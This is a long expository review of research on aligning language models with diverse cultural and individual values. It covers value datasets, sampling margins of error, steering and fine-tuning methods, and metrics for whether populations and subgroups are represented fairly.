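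The spread within countries is probably smaller than it looks. If the requests were evenly split between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension depends on about seven choices. Someone who picked among the three prepared answers at random would usually score between 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so chance alone produces a lot of variation. This makes the 41% figure uncertain, but it can't explain why models so rarely wrote a traditional answer. Also, the similarity between countries was found on everyday requests, and countries may well differ more on questions about family duty.

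Zhang and colleagues told one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither value. Models trained on such sets learned preferences that they had failed to learn from ordinary sets.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to see how opinions differ on a single question. Raters also explained 44% of their choices, and could use these explanations to mention things missing from all four answers.

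### Written norms and members' own accounts

A developer can also start from existing text. CultureBank, one of the sources that Yao and colleagues used for their questions, contains 22,990 descriptions of cultural behaviour taken from social media. The writers didn't have to choose from a list, so their descriptions can include customs that no survey designer thought of. But they weren't selected to represent the culture they describe, and a post about a country may come from a tourist. People also tend to post about what is unusual or annoying.

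Asking members directly avoids this problem. Participants in Re3Culture picked a topic and completed sentences such as "people are encouraged to" or "people should avoid", then ranked the results by importance. One example in the instructions, which presents looking after one's parents as a family duty in Singapore, resembles the woman's dilemma. The exercise produced 21,631 principles, all structured descriptions.

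| Source | Who answered | Language | What they could not easily say |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench | Survey respondents in many countries | Widely spoken local languages | Anything outside the listed options, including conditions |
| PRISM | 1,500 online workers born in 75 countries | English | That they preferred an answer no model had written |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 raters in five countries | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | The same, though the answers vary more and many raters gave reasons |
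| CultureBank | Nobody; the text comes from social media | That of the posts | Nothing was off limits, but people who don't post are missing |
| Re3Culture | Members of four Asian cultures | Local languages | Values missing from a menu, unless they added them |

### PLURAL: from survey answers to dilemmas

Agarwal and colleagues tried to combine the broad coverage of a survey with the format of a conversation. They started with answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and sorted the questions into 59 groups. They kept the 41 groups about how people should behave or what is worth pursuing, and dropped those about facts, such as whether elections are fair, or personal habits, such as how often someone attends religious services. The first release covers 100 people from each of 20 countries.

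A language model then used one person's demographic details and answers to one group of questions to generate five situations in which that person might ask an AI for advice, each with an answer the person should prefer and one the person should reject. A second step expanded the answers into full replies. The paper reports about 500,000 sets in total, though 2,000 people, 41 question groups and five situations work out to 410,000.

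To check what the generated replies preserved from the survey, the researchers trained a simple program to predict which of five countries a person came from. It was right 89.4% of the time with the original survey answers and 78.0% with the generated replies, compared with 20% for random guessing. People within a country also differed from each other about as much in the replies as in the survey. The replies therefore keep much of the survey's information. However, a model that can infer from a profile that someone is Japanese could also make the replies recognisable by adding stereotypes. The researchers reduced this risk by comparing each preferred reply with the rejected one, which cancels any cultural details that both contain, and they checked some of the text by hand.

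A harder problem is that the respondents never saw the dilemmas. A woman might tell the interviewer that family and work are both very important to her. If the model then writes a dilemma about a job abroad, it has to infer which she would put first. The instructions also required it to "take sides" and avoid neutrality, so a mild survey answer can become a firm recommendation. Researchers could test this by giving new participants both the survey and the dilemmas, then checking whether they choose the replies the model predicts from their survey answers.

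PLURAL selects questions using a rule from the psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose work Schwartz built on, but it doesn't use Schwartz's categories. The researchers tested trained models against GLOBE, a separate framework of nine cultural dimensions. The dataset also keeps views that many developers would refuse to act on. For example, if a respondent thought bribery was justifiable, the preferred reply defends bribery.

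### Re3Culture: whose values, which contexts and what signals

Yao and colleagues set out to test three choices that anyone describing a culture's values has to make: whose values count, in which situations to look for them, and what kind of evidence reveals them. They report more than 700 participants in their summary and 924 in their detailed count. Their reported averages imply that only about 504 participants wrote principles and answered concrete questions, including about 100 in Japan and 97 in South Korea.

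For each concrete question, participants ranked the values at stake, wrote an answer, and listed responses to avoid. They did this twice, once for what their community expects and once for what they personally believe. One participant in Singapore considered whether a person should stay in the background and not seek the spotlight. For the community, this participant ranked modesty and restraint first and rewarding competence and achievement second. For themselves, they ranked rewarding competence and achievement first. A description of "Singaporean values" could use either ranking, so a developer has to say which one it uses.

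The size of the gaps between personal and community answers is hard to judge because reviewers checked for them. If more than 80% of someone's personal answers closely resembled their answers for the community, reviewers sent the work back for revision, so a person who agreed with their community about nearly everything would have had to find differences.

The researchers compared people's scores on Schwartz's 21-item questionnaire with how they ranked values in concrete cases. When two values were at stake, the questionnaire predicted which one the person would put first about 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and rights, but self-direction was about three times as prominent as conformity in questions about personal life choices. This agrees with the complaint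 behind Axies that a person's priorities depend on context. But the 53% doesn't prove that the scores are useless, since the short questionnaire is imprecise and a language model translated people's rankings into Schwartz's ten values before the comparison.

The researchers went back to PRISM and had a model classify the reasons people gave for their ratings. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. The 11.4% figure probably understates the role of values, since someone may call an answer helpful because it fits their priorities. People with different values can also give the same final answer. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation. The first cared about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order, so they might disagree about a true report that could cause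 panic.

Re3Culture depends on Schwartz's framework in several places. Participants completed his questionnaire, along with one based on Hofstede's dimensions, and the researchers used Schwartz's ten values to compare people's rankings across topics. A filter kept only questions that engaged a value from Schwartz, Hofstede or two other frameworks, so values outside all four were less likely to come up.

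For the rankings, the researchers considered Schwartz's labels too abstract for ordinary participants. They wrote a list of 396 values in plain language, such as "being honest while staying tactful", and showed each participant a short selection. The wording comes from 544,447 statements that language models produced, mostly while playing members of 22 cultures, yet the same study finds that models are poor substitutes for real members of a culture. Participants could add their own values, but people tend to choose from the options they are shown. A list drawn from the 21,631 principles that members wrote would be a safer starting point.

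### One norm, a stereotype or an invented difference

Letting one answer stand for all of a country's people misrepresents the country. The datasets in PlurVA-LLM, a 2026 competition on pluralistic value alignment, differ in how far they do this. According to Kotalawala and Jayatilleke, who entered the competition, the Chinese dataset presents value conflicts from daily life and counts exactly one of four options as correct, while the Indonesian dataset keeps the votes of five citizens on each question. The team's model got 65.1% of the Indonesian test questions right when trained on only the majority's answer. Using all five votes raised this to 68.9%, so the dissenting votes contained useful evidence.

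The Sri Lankan questions are all in Sinhala, although the team also mentions the country's Tamil, Muslim and Burgher communities in its instructions to the model. The team's system scored 91.6% on these questions. This score measures agreement with answers to questions in Sinhala, so a developer can't use it to learn how Tamil speakers would describe their values.

Naming a country in a prompt can make a model's answers less representative of that country. In one survey, about 31% of both Russians and Americans called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested chose this answer 0.8% of the time by default. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, it chose the answer 73.9% of the time and cited Orthodox Christian morality. It chose "morally acceptable" only 0.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% of Russians. Naming Russia produced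 a stereotype, and with it a difference between two groups that were about equally likely to call it unacceptable. Across all the questions, naming the country did bring the model's answers closer to that country's, so a good average score can hide errors like this one.

Yao and colleagues found related faults in newer models. Simulated members of a culture differed less from each other than real members did. The simulations also tended to match people's views of what their community believes more closely than people's own beliefs. Adding details such as age and region didn't solve the problem.

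Researchers can also exaggerate differences through the questions they select. Re3Culture includes a question only if models playing different cultures gave substantially different answers and participants then rated it at least 4 for cultural distinctiveness. This is a sensible way to find informative cases, but it excludes questions on which the four cultures agree, so the dataset can't show how much they have in common. A developer who builds descriptions from it should add some questions that weren't chosen for their distinctiveness.

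### How many people a description needs

Suppose that 60% of the people asked in the woman's country say that a grown child should stay near frail parents. If they are a random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave that answer and n is the number of people asked. With 100 people, this is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.096. The true share is then probably between 50% and 70%. The table applies the formula to samples of different sizes, using PLURAL's division of each country by sex, four age bands and three levels of education, and assuming that all the subgroups are equally large.

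| Who is described | People asked | Margin of error | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country, full survey | 1,200 | ±2.8 points | 57% to 63% |
| The country, PLURAL sample | 100 | ±9.6 points | 50% to 70% |
| One sex in one age band | about 12 | ±28 points | 32% to 88% |
| The same, with one level of education | about 4 | too few for the formula | almost anything |

A developer who wants to know what older women with little schooling think would rely on about four people. To estimate the views of each of the 24 subgroups to within 5 percentage points, a survey would need about 369 people per subgroup, or nearly 8,900 per country. Comparing groups is even harder. If 60 of 100 people in one country and 50 of 100 in another agree with a statement, the margin of error on the difference is almost 14 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

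Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 people per country because simulations showed that samples of this size closely reproduce the country's mix of sex, age and education. But answers from so few people can still be imprecise. They could reduce this problem for whole countries by applying their method to everyone in the survey. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from PRISM, the groups' preferences varied so much that the ten most popular models were hard to tell apart.

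Re3Culture contains 6,402 answers to 4,219 different questions, or about 1.5 answers per question. Researchers can combine answers on a topic such as family, but they have too few to tell what share of South Koreans would answer a given question in a particular way.

The margin of error covers only the error due to chance in sampling. If PRISM had a million participants, the margins would be tiny, but the dataset would still describe people who speak English and work online. A description should therefore state who answered as well as how many. An invented description of the woman's country might read: "Of 1,200 adults interviewed at home, 60% said a grown child should stay near frail parents, and 25% said the child should decide. Men's and women's answers were too close to tell apart. The interviewers did not ask about paid care."

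With this description, a model can take into account that both views are common and that the survey didn't cover the condition that matters most to the woman. Yao and colleagues suggest starting from what is known about a community when there is little evidence about the user, and revising it as the user says more. Once the woman mentions that her brother doesn't help, her account should take priority over the 60%.

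## Making a model follow the described values

The woman has said that her parents' care comes before the job abroad and that her brother doesn't help. To make a model follow this description of her values when it answers her, a developer can put the description in the prompt, add examples of her past choices, adjust the model's internal states while it writes, train the model further, or combine several models.

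### Where a description can enter

The cheapest way to make a model follow the described values is for the developer to put the description in the prompt, before the question. The same model can then serve the next user with a different description. This works even with models that are available only through a company's own servers. The extra text makes each answer slightly slower and more expensive.

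Demonstrations also go into the prompt. When a person's recorded choices number in the hundreds, a search program can retrieve the few that most resemble the new question.

Activation steering works inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. To find the direction that corresponds to a value, a developer runs the model on pairs of texts, one that expresses the value and one that doesn't, and compares the activations. While the model writes an answer, a program adds this direction to them:

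h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the direction and α is the strength. The model needs no retraining, but the developer needs access to its internals, which most commercial providers don't give. Too little strength has no effect, and too much makes the text incoherent.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model learns either to reproduce good answers or, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on for one user and off for the next.

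Developers have to prepare steering directions and adapters before the user arrives. With Schwartz's list, they can do this once for all nineteen values and reuse the results for everybody. Free-text values don't come from a fixed list, so a value like "someone my parents trust can reach them quickly" would need its own set of contrasting texts. A framework therefore has an advantage for developers who use these methods instead of prompting alone, but not for those who only prompt.

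| Where the description enters | What it requires | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Only text | Individuals, and descriptions that change often |
| Retrieved demonstrations | A record of past choices | Judgements that people find hard to put into words |
| Activation steering | Access to internal states; contrasting texts for each value | A short, fixed list of values |
| Fine-tuning | Access to the weights; from about a hundred examples to many thousands | Stable documents, or values that many users share |
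| Several models | A trained model for each community; several model runs per answer | Groups, especially when users want a range of views |

### Selecting two values for each question

The strongest comparison of these methods for a value framework comes from Poole and Jahanbakhsh. They started with 959 people from a nationally representative US sample who had completed the 57-portrait questionnaire. Since many profiles were alike, they kept 152 that differed as much as possible, including eight with each of the nineteen values as a top priority. Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas that set two of Schwartz's values against each other, and other models checked that both sides were defensible. The researchers used most of the dilemmas for training material and kept 132 for the final test, which gave 20,064 answers per method (152 × 132).

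The table applies their selection rule (centred score times relevance, keeping the two highest products) to the woman's question, with invented numbers.

| Value | Her score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring) | +1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Universalism (nature) | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | +0.7 | 1 | +0.7 |
| Tradition | +0.1 | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| Stimulation | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
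| Power (resources) | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

Nature is her second-highest priority, but the prompt leaves it out because it isn't relevant to the job offer. The prompt lists caring and achievement, with short definitions, as values she holds strongly. It also lists as lower priorities up to two relevant values that she scores below her own average, in this case resources and stimulation.

In her case, however, the two selected values are the two sides of the dilemma. The prompt names them but omits their scores of 1.2 and 0.7, so the model could reasonably tell her to go or to stay. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tried attaching a strength to each value. It found that the ten models tested responded unevenly to the requested strengths and that one strong value tended to dominate the others. A sentence saying that her parents come first, and when they don't, would help her more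 than either method.

### What the comparison found

A rating model scored how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then calculated the correlation between the order of these ratings and the order of the person's own scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Another model graded the logic of each answer from 1 to 5. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

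| What the model received | Match with the person's profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full score profile, in words | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Adapters trained with DPO | 0.377 | 3.70 |
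| Adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity barely helped, while the full profile helped more and selecting the relevant values helped most. The methods that need no access to the model's internals ranked the same on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where selection reached 0.354 and the full profile reached 0.214.

Most of the advantage over the full profile seems to come from naming the lower-priority values. In a smaller run, removing them from the prompt reduced the match from 0.363 to 0.295, about the level of the full profile. The full-profile prompt also listed low priorities, but it instructed the model to embody "these values" without excluding them. A clearer instruction might have narrowed the gap.

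People noticed a much smaller effect than the correlations suggest. When 51 participants rated answers on a six-point scale, selection in the prompt raised their ratings of the targeted values from 4.44 to 4.62. No one had people rate the values expressed in the adapters' answers, so the 0.522 depends entirely on the rating model. That model's ratings correlated moderately with people's (0.48), but such ratings can be unstable. When Kim and colleagues used several models to score the same texts, the scores conflicted on whether a text supported or opposed the value for 48% of the texts. Having the models rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%.

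The loss of logical quality is probably smaller than the judge's scores suggest. Human raters gave the adapters' answers 3.88, while the judge gave them 3.41. The judge also gave lower scores to answers based on personal ambition or pleasure even when only the prompt had changed, so it may have been penalizing the values rather than the reasoning.

Self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to steer towards. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that these values conflict with the model's cautious, helpful defaults. In their results, the best method raised the group of users with the worst match from −0.04 to 0.41, a gain of 0.45, and the group with the best match from 0.24 to 0.61, a gain of 0.37. People whose priorities differ most from the model's can therefore gain the most from steering and still end up with the worst match.

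### Selection and the framework are separate

This study shows that a model benefits from receiving the relevant part of a person's values. It doesn't show that a framework is better than free text, because no condition used free text. Schwartz's list also shaped the dilemmas, the selection and the ratings, so a paragraph in someone's own words would have been at a disadvantage.

A developer can apply the same idea to ordinary language. A model could read the woman's description, pick the two sentences that matter most to the question, and add anything she has said she is willing to compromise on.

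It is also unclear which training method works best. Nie and colleagues trained three small models only on survey ratings. They recorded how important each model rated 594 statements of Schwartz's values, then changed the ratings for one value at a time to the lowest score. They then had the retrained models judge disputes posted on Reddit. On average, the verdicts moved in the expected direction by 5 to 18.5 points, depending on the model. DPO and activation steering moved them by about one point at most, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

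DPO may have done better in the other study because Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained on full pieces of advice, while Nie and colleagues used short statements. The scoring also favors any model that becomes less willing to judge, because it gives half credit for neutral verdicts. A model that moved 5 percentage points from each side to neutral would gain 5 points. Conformity did not transfer on any of the three models, even though their survey answers about it had changed.

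### Training on a document

A developer can also train a model on a text that wasn't written as a list of values. *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2024) used IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A program split the guidelines into 78 passages and the declaration into 38. A larger model then wrote questions about each passage and used the passage to answer them. If a passage concerned values, the model also wrote a question with two answers, one faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. The researchers trained a small model on the first group of questions and answers, then used DPO to make it prefer the faithful answers in the second.

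In comparisons by a judge model, the trained models won 60% to 65% of the time, but only 39% to 49% when they also received a retrieved passage. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because the program retrieved a single passage, which may often have been the wrong one. The main comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, an ordinary model with the whole document in its prompt. The test questions came from the same process as the training questions, and no people took part in the evaluation.

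The process turned the 38 passages of the Declaration into about 140,000 examples, so most of the situations in them must come from the larger model's idea of what the Declaration implies. A developer who uses this method should ask people who know the Declaration to check a sample of the paired answers, since the trained model would learn any misreading in them.

The method suits an organisation with a long, stable document and many users. It would not suit the woman well, because her paragraph is short and the developer would have to retrain the model whenever she changed her mind.

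### How ordinary training narrows the answers

The usual training for chat makes models easier to instruct, but it often makes them worse at picking up a person's judgements from examples. Sorensen's dissertation shows that it also reduces the variety of their answers. In one test, three models made 100 attempts at each of 22 simple tasks with many correct answers, such as naming a make and model of car. The chat versions of Gemma and Qwen gave an average of only five or six different correct answers per task, and Llama's gave 24.

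This affects how well a model can represent a population. If half the people in a country would tell the woman to go, a model that gives the same advice nearly every time can't match that split. Sorensen measured the distance between the distribution of models' answers and the distribution of answers in GlobalOpinionQA, where 0 means the two are identical. For Gemma, the distance was 0.094 before chat training and 0.270 after.

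*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy that needs no value framework. Each training example starts with a plain description of a task, such as predicting one person's politeness ratings, followed by a series of that person's answers in random order. The model learns only to predict the answers. It has only the description to go on for the first answer, so it does best by spreading its probability over all plausible answers, then narrowing its predictions to fit the answers it has seen. The researchers assembled more than 90 such tasks from over 40 sources and tested the models on sources they had kept out of training.

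The trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama gave between 32 and 41 different correct answers in the test of variety. On individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the trained Gemma's accuracy was 42.6%, only slightly above the chat version's 40.4%. But based on the reported losses, the trained version typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 26%, compared with about 2% for the chat version, which was often very sure of the wrong answer. The original model, before any chat training, already reached about 22%, so the method mostly avoids a decline that chat training causes.

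Models trained this way often ignored specific requests, such as answering in five words, so they would need more work before they could serve as advisers. They are better suited to developers who want to predict how people will answer, or to give raters a more varied set of answers to compare.

### Several models instead of one

*Modular Pluralism* takes the variety from separate models. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, trained six small "community" models on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each one comments on a question, and a larger model uses the comments in one of three ways:

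- for Overton pluralism, it summarises all of them;
- for steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the perspective the user asked for and answers on that basis;
- for distributional pluralism, it works out the probability of each answer separately for each comment, and a program averages these according to the size of the communities.

Suppose three communities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, and their comments lead to probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 that the woman should take the job. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54.

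The method raised ChatGPT's accuracy at predicting the most common answers of US groups from 53.1% to 56.4%. The gain was largest for political parties, which is consistent with the community models having been trained on political texts. If a community is missing, a developer can train one more small model without changing the others. But a model trained on a community's media can miss what its members believe, and it treats them as if they all held the same views. A developer could instead try giving the larger model a written description of each community. This would cost less, and members could correct the description.

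### When moving one value moves others

A developer who makes a model care more about security may also make it less adventurous. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured such side effects on four models, using 29,568 combinations of a situation, a value and an action. Their simplest measure compares the change in another value with the change in the target:

side effect on value w = average change in w / size of the average change in the target

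If security rises by 0.20 and stimulation falls by 0.10, the side effect on stimulation is −0.5. A second measure, the "tax", is how closely the changes in different values track each other from case to case. Chen and Shen found that interventions with similar effects on the target could have different taxes, and that conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most closely tied to the others.

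The links between values look weak on average. With prompts, the overall tax was between 0.09 and 0.15. It can be this low only if the calculation leaves out each value's perfect correlation with itself. For ten values, the tax is then three times the typical correlation between two different values, so a tax of 0.12 means a correlation of about 0.04. The training results are also hard to interpret. According to the text, supervised fine-tuning produced larger gains than DPO, but in the table its best gain is 0.029, compared with 0.125 for DPO.

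Researchers also disagree about whether these shifts are a drawback. Chen and Shen count any joint movement as a tax because the developer loses precision. Poole and Jahanbakhsh consider it useful that steering an answer towards one value also moves it towards neighbouring values on the circle, since a person who holds one usually cares about the others. In their human ratings, average scores for values outside the target barely changed (from 3.99 to 4.00 for other relevant values and from 3.23 to 3.24 for irrelevant ones), though increases and decreases could have cancelled out. A developer who steers towards a value should therefore check the others individually and ask the user whether any change is unwelcome.

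### What happens after the first answer

Most of these tests stop after one answer, but people who ask for advice usually reply. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied ten-turn conversations in which another model played the user. They steered three assistant models towards one value in a conflicting pair, either self-direction and security or universalism and power, while the simulated user argued for the same value or the opposing one. At each turn, a small classifier used the assistant's activations to estimate which value was stronger.

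Without any steering, all three assistants leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the assistant's instructions and the user called for opposing values, the assistant followed the side that matched this leaning in 39 of 48 cases, whether that side was the instructions or the user. The 48 cases come from only three models and ten scenarios, so they are not fully independent.

Steering with instructions in the prompt kept the text fluent, but the effect often faded. In one case, Llama 8B moved towards power for the first three or four turns but was back on the universalism side by the seventh. Reminders during the conversation didn't reliably prevent this. Activation steering held its direction better but sometimes made the model repeat itself endlessly. When the researchers steered Qwen towards security, its coherence score fell from about 84 out of 100 to 25 or less.

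When the instructions matched the user's values, they added little for two of the three models, because the user's messages already accounted for most of the shift. This is good news for the woman, who will probably mention her parents again. A stored description matters more in the first answer and in later ones where she doesn't repeat herself. But real users may be less persistent than the simulated one, and nobody has checked the classifier against people's judgements of these conversations. Developers should test whole conversations, including some where the user holds values that the model's answers don't favour.

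### How far a model should mirror a user

The main argument for mirroring the woman's values is that she has to live with the decision. A model that ignores them falls back on its own leanings, so it isn't neutral either. If those leanings favour independence, people who put their families first will keep getting advice that suits someone with different values.

However, people sometimes benefit from hearing views they don't share. Liscio and colleagues cite research in which exposure to opposing reasons reduced people's negative views of their ideological opponents. A model that follows a mistaken profile can also reinforce the mistake, because the user may take its advice as confirmation. Advice that follows a user's values could also harm other people, for example if a man who values power wants his sister to give up her share of an inheritance.

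Mirroring can also make a model more persuasive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that someone could use the same profile to tailor messages to influence a person. They recommend informed consent that people can withdraw, and telling users when a system has tailored content to their values. In their experiment, however, they instructed the model not to name the values, to take a clear side and to keep to two to four sentences, which leaves little room for the other side. These instructions are reasonable in an experiment, where naming a value could inflate the ratings, but a developer shouldn't copy them into a product.

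A reasonable compromise is to let the user's values decide how the model weighs the options, but not which facts it reports or whether it considers other people. The model could tell the woman that, because she puts her parents' care first, it would advise against the job unless someone they trust can look after them every day. It could add that the post lasts only two years and may not come up again, and ask what her parents want. If she answers that they are urging her to go, the model should go by her answer rather than the stored description.

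## Checking whether people are represented fairly

A developer might claim that a model represents the people of the woman's country. Nobody can test this claim until the developer states what the model should do with disagreement and whose judgements decide whether it has succeeded. Wu and Bodhwani organise their October 2026 survey around these two questions. The developer could aim to cover the views of the whole population or to match the percentages among women over 60, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

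### A separate test for each aim

If the aim is to cover a range of views, Wu and Bodhwani suggest two measures:

coverage = views that both people and the model give / all views that people give

validity = views that both people and the model give / all views that the model gives

Suppose people in her country hold five views on the woman's question: go, go on conditions, stay, let the parents decide, and make the brother take over. The model gives the first three and a fourth that nobody holds, moving the parents abroad against their will. Its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. Without the validity measure, a model could improve its result by listing every view it can think of. The developer also has to count rewordings of the same view only once. Otherwise, giving "go" twice in different words would raise the model's validity to 4/5 without improving the answer.

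The wording of a judge's instructions can change whether two views in free text count as a match. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 60 questions and opinions that users wrote themselves. The original instructions ask a judge model whether a user would feel that the whole answer represents their view, which often favours answers that take one side. The researchers instead asked whether the answer contains at least one clear view that matches the user's. An answer that gives three views could fail under the original instructions and pass under the new ones, so a developer should choose the wording before seeing any results.

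For a model that should follow a stated perspective, the test is whether its answers move towards that perspective. Suppose 40% of a group would tell the woman to go, and the model says "go" in 80% of its runs. The developer describes the group in the prompt, and the model stops saying "go" altogether. It is still 40 points from the group, now in the other direction. Wu and Bodhwani therefore measure

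gain = distance from the group before steering − distance from the group after steering

Here the gain is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. If the model had moved to 50%, the gain would have been 0.3. The test should also include questions where the group agrees with everyone else, since the model's answers to those should barely change.

When the aim is to match how common each answer is, a standard measure is total variation distance:

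TV = ½ × Σ |share of people who give an answer − share the model gives it|

The measure is 0 when the two match perfectly and 1 when they have no answers in common. Wu and Bodhwani use two invented cases to show what it can miss. In one, two equally large groups disagree about option A, and the model attributes each group's view to the other.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
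| People who choose A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's prediction | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| TV | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The model matches the population as a whole perfectly but is badly wrong about everyone in it. A developer who reports only the last column would miss these errors.

In the other case, people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only ½ × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, even though the model assigns 0% to an answer that one person in ten gives. A prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% has the same distance but includes all three answers. The loss −ln(p), which Sorensen and colleagues used for value profiles, distinguishes the two predictions because it is infinite when someone gives an answer to which the model assigned 0%.

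A zero can also come from too few runs. If a model gives an answer 10% of the time, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that the answer won't appear in 20 runs. In 100 runs, the chance is about 1 in 38,000.

### Differences that disappear between countries

A model's answers can be fairly close to those of real people in every country and still make all countries look alike. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*. They calculated how far each country's answers lie from the average of all countries, then divided the figure for simulated respondents by the figure for real ones. At 100%, the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones do. A lower figure means that the model understates the differences, and a higher one that it exaggerates them.

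Four models played 300 respondents per country, answering six questions from the World Values Survey for six countries and a personality test for three.

| What the model was told about each respondent | Differences between countries, compared with real ones |
|---|---|
| Only the country | 184% to 501% |
| A profile expanded from a one-line persona | 44% to 99% |
| A profile with many sampled attributes | 14% to 59% |

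The most detailed profiles usually came closest to each country's real answers but preserved the least difference between countries. Both can be true because real countries differ much less from each other than these models differ from people. On the World Values Survey, replacing every country's answers with the six-country average would cause an error only 9.3% as large as a typical model's.

Some of the flattening comes from the experiment's design, because the program sampled the attributes in the detailed profiles without regard to country. The measure also ignores the direction of differences between countries, so a model that swapped two countries' answers would still score 100%, just as the reversed groups above match the overall average.

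### Subgroups in Singapore

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied differences within one country. They used the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 questions from the World Values Survey and defined 98 subgroups by sex, age, ethnicity, religion and pairs of these, such as Malay women. Each subgroup had at least 30 members, and the researchers represented it by its most common answer to each question.

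They then measured disagreement with a Modal Diversity Score, which is 0 if every subgroup has the same most common answer and close to 1 if the subgroups are spread evenly over many answers:

score = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) / log₂(min(S, C))

p(m) is the share of subgroups whose most common answer is m, S is the number of subgroups, and C is the number of options. For example, one question is how worried people are about a war involving Singapore. Of the twelve groups by sex and age, the four groups of women aged 35 and over most often said "very much", and the other eight "not much". With four options, the score is 0.918/2, or about 0.46.

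The subgroups differed most on religious values (0.318 on average) and least on questions about trust and membership (0.084). On 49 of the 214 questions, all subgroups had the same most common answer. The ranking of topics depends heavily on the measure. When Tan and colleagues compared all the answers in each subgroup and accounted for the distance between options, religion still ranked first, but the overall ranking was almost unrelated to the original one. Using only the most common answer can also leave out a large minority, such as the 39% of a subgroup who choose one option when 40% choose another.

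The researchers trained seven small open models on 50 of the subgroups and tested them on the other 48, which combined characteristics in new ways. A model might learn about Chinese Singaporeans and about Buddhists, then have to answer as a Chinese Buddhist. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 62.4%, above the 57.4% that GPT-4.1 reached without this training.

The gain is real, but the test is easier than "unseen subgroups" suggests, because the questions were the same as in training and the same 2,012 people made up the old and new subgroups. A model could improve a good deal just by learning the most common Singaporean answer to each question. Comparing the model with a rule that gives every subgroup that answer would show how much it had learned about the subgroups.

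The training helped much less with open-ended answers. A judge model compared the small models' answers with GPT-4.1's. The small models' win rate on values rose by an average of 2.2 percentage points, and several of the changes were not statistically significant. Choosing the right number on a scale is apparently a different skill from explaining a view in words.

### Who gained least

Before training, the models were best at predicting the answers of younger, male, Chinese and Christian groups. The table gives results for four groups by age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual answer as a share of the scale.

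| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay, 55 to 64 | 39.7% | 55.2% | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Malay, 35 to 44 | 38.1% | 56.9% | 0.311 | 0.199 |
| Chinese, 25 to 34 | 48.5% | 67.7% | 0.239 | 0.145 |
| Chinese, 16 to 24 | 48.9% | 65.3% | 0.232 | 0.155 |

Malays aged 55 to 64 started with the second-lowest accuracy of the thirteen groups in this set and gained the least, at 15.5 points. Among groups defined by ethnicity and religion, however, Chinese Protestants and Chinese people without a religion started with the highest accuracy and gained the least, while Indian Hindus gained the most.

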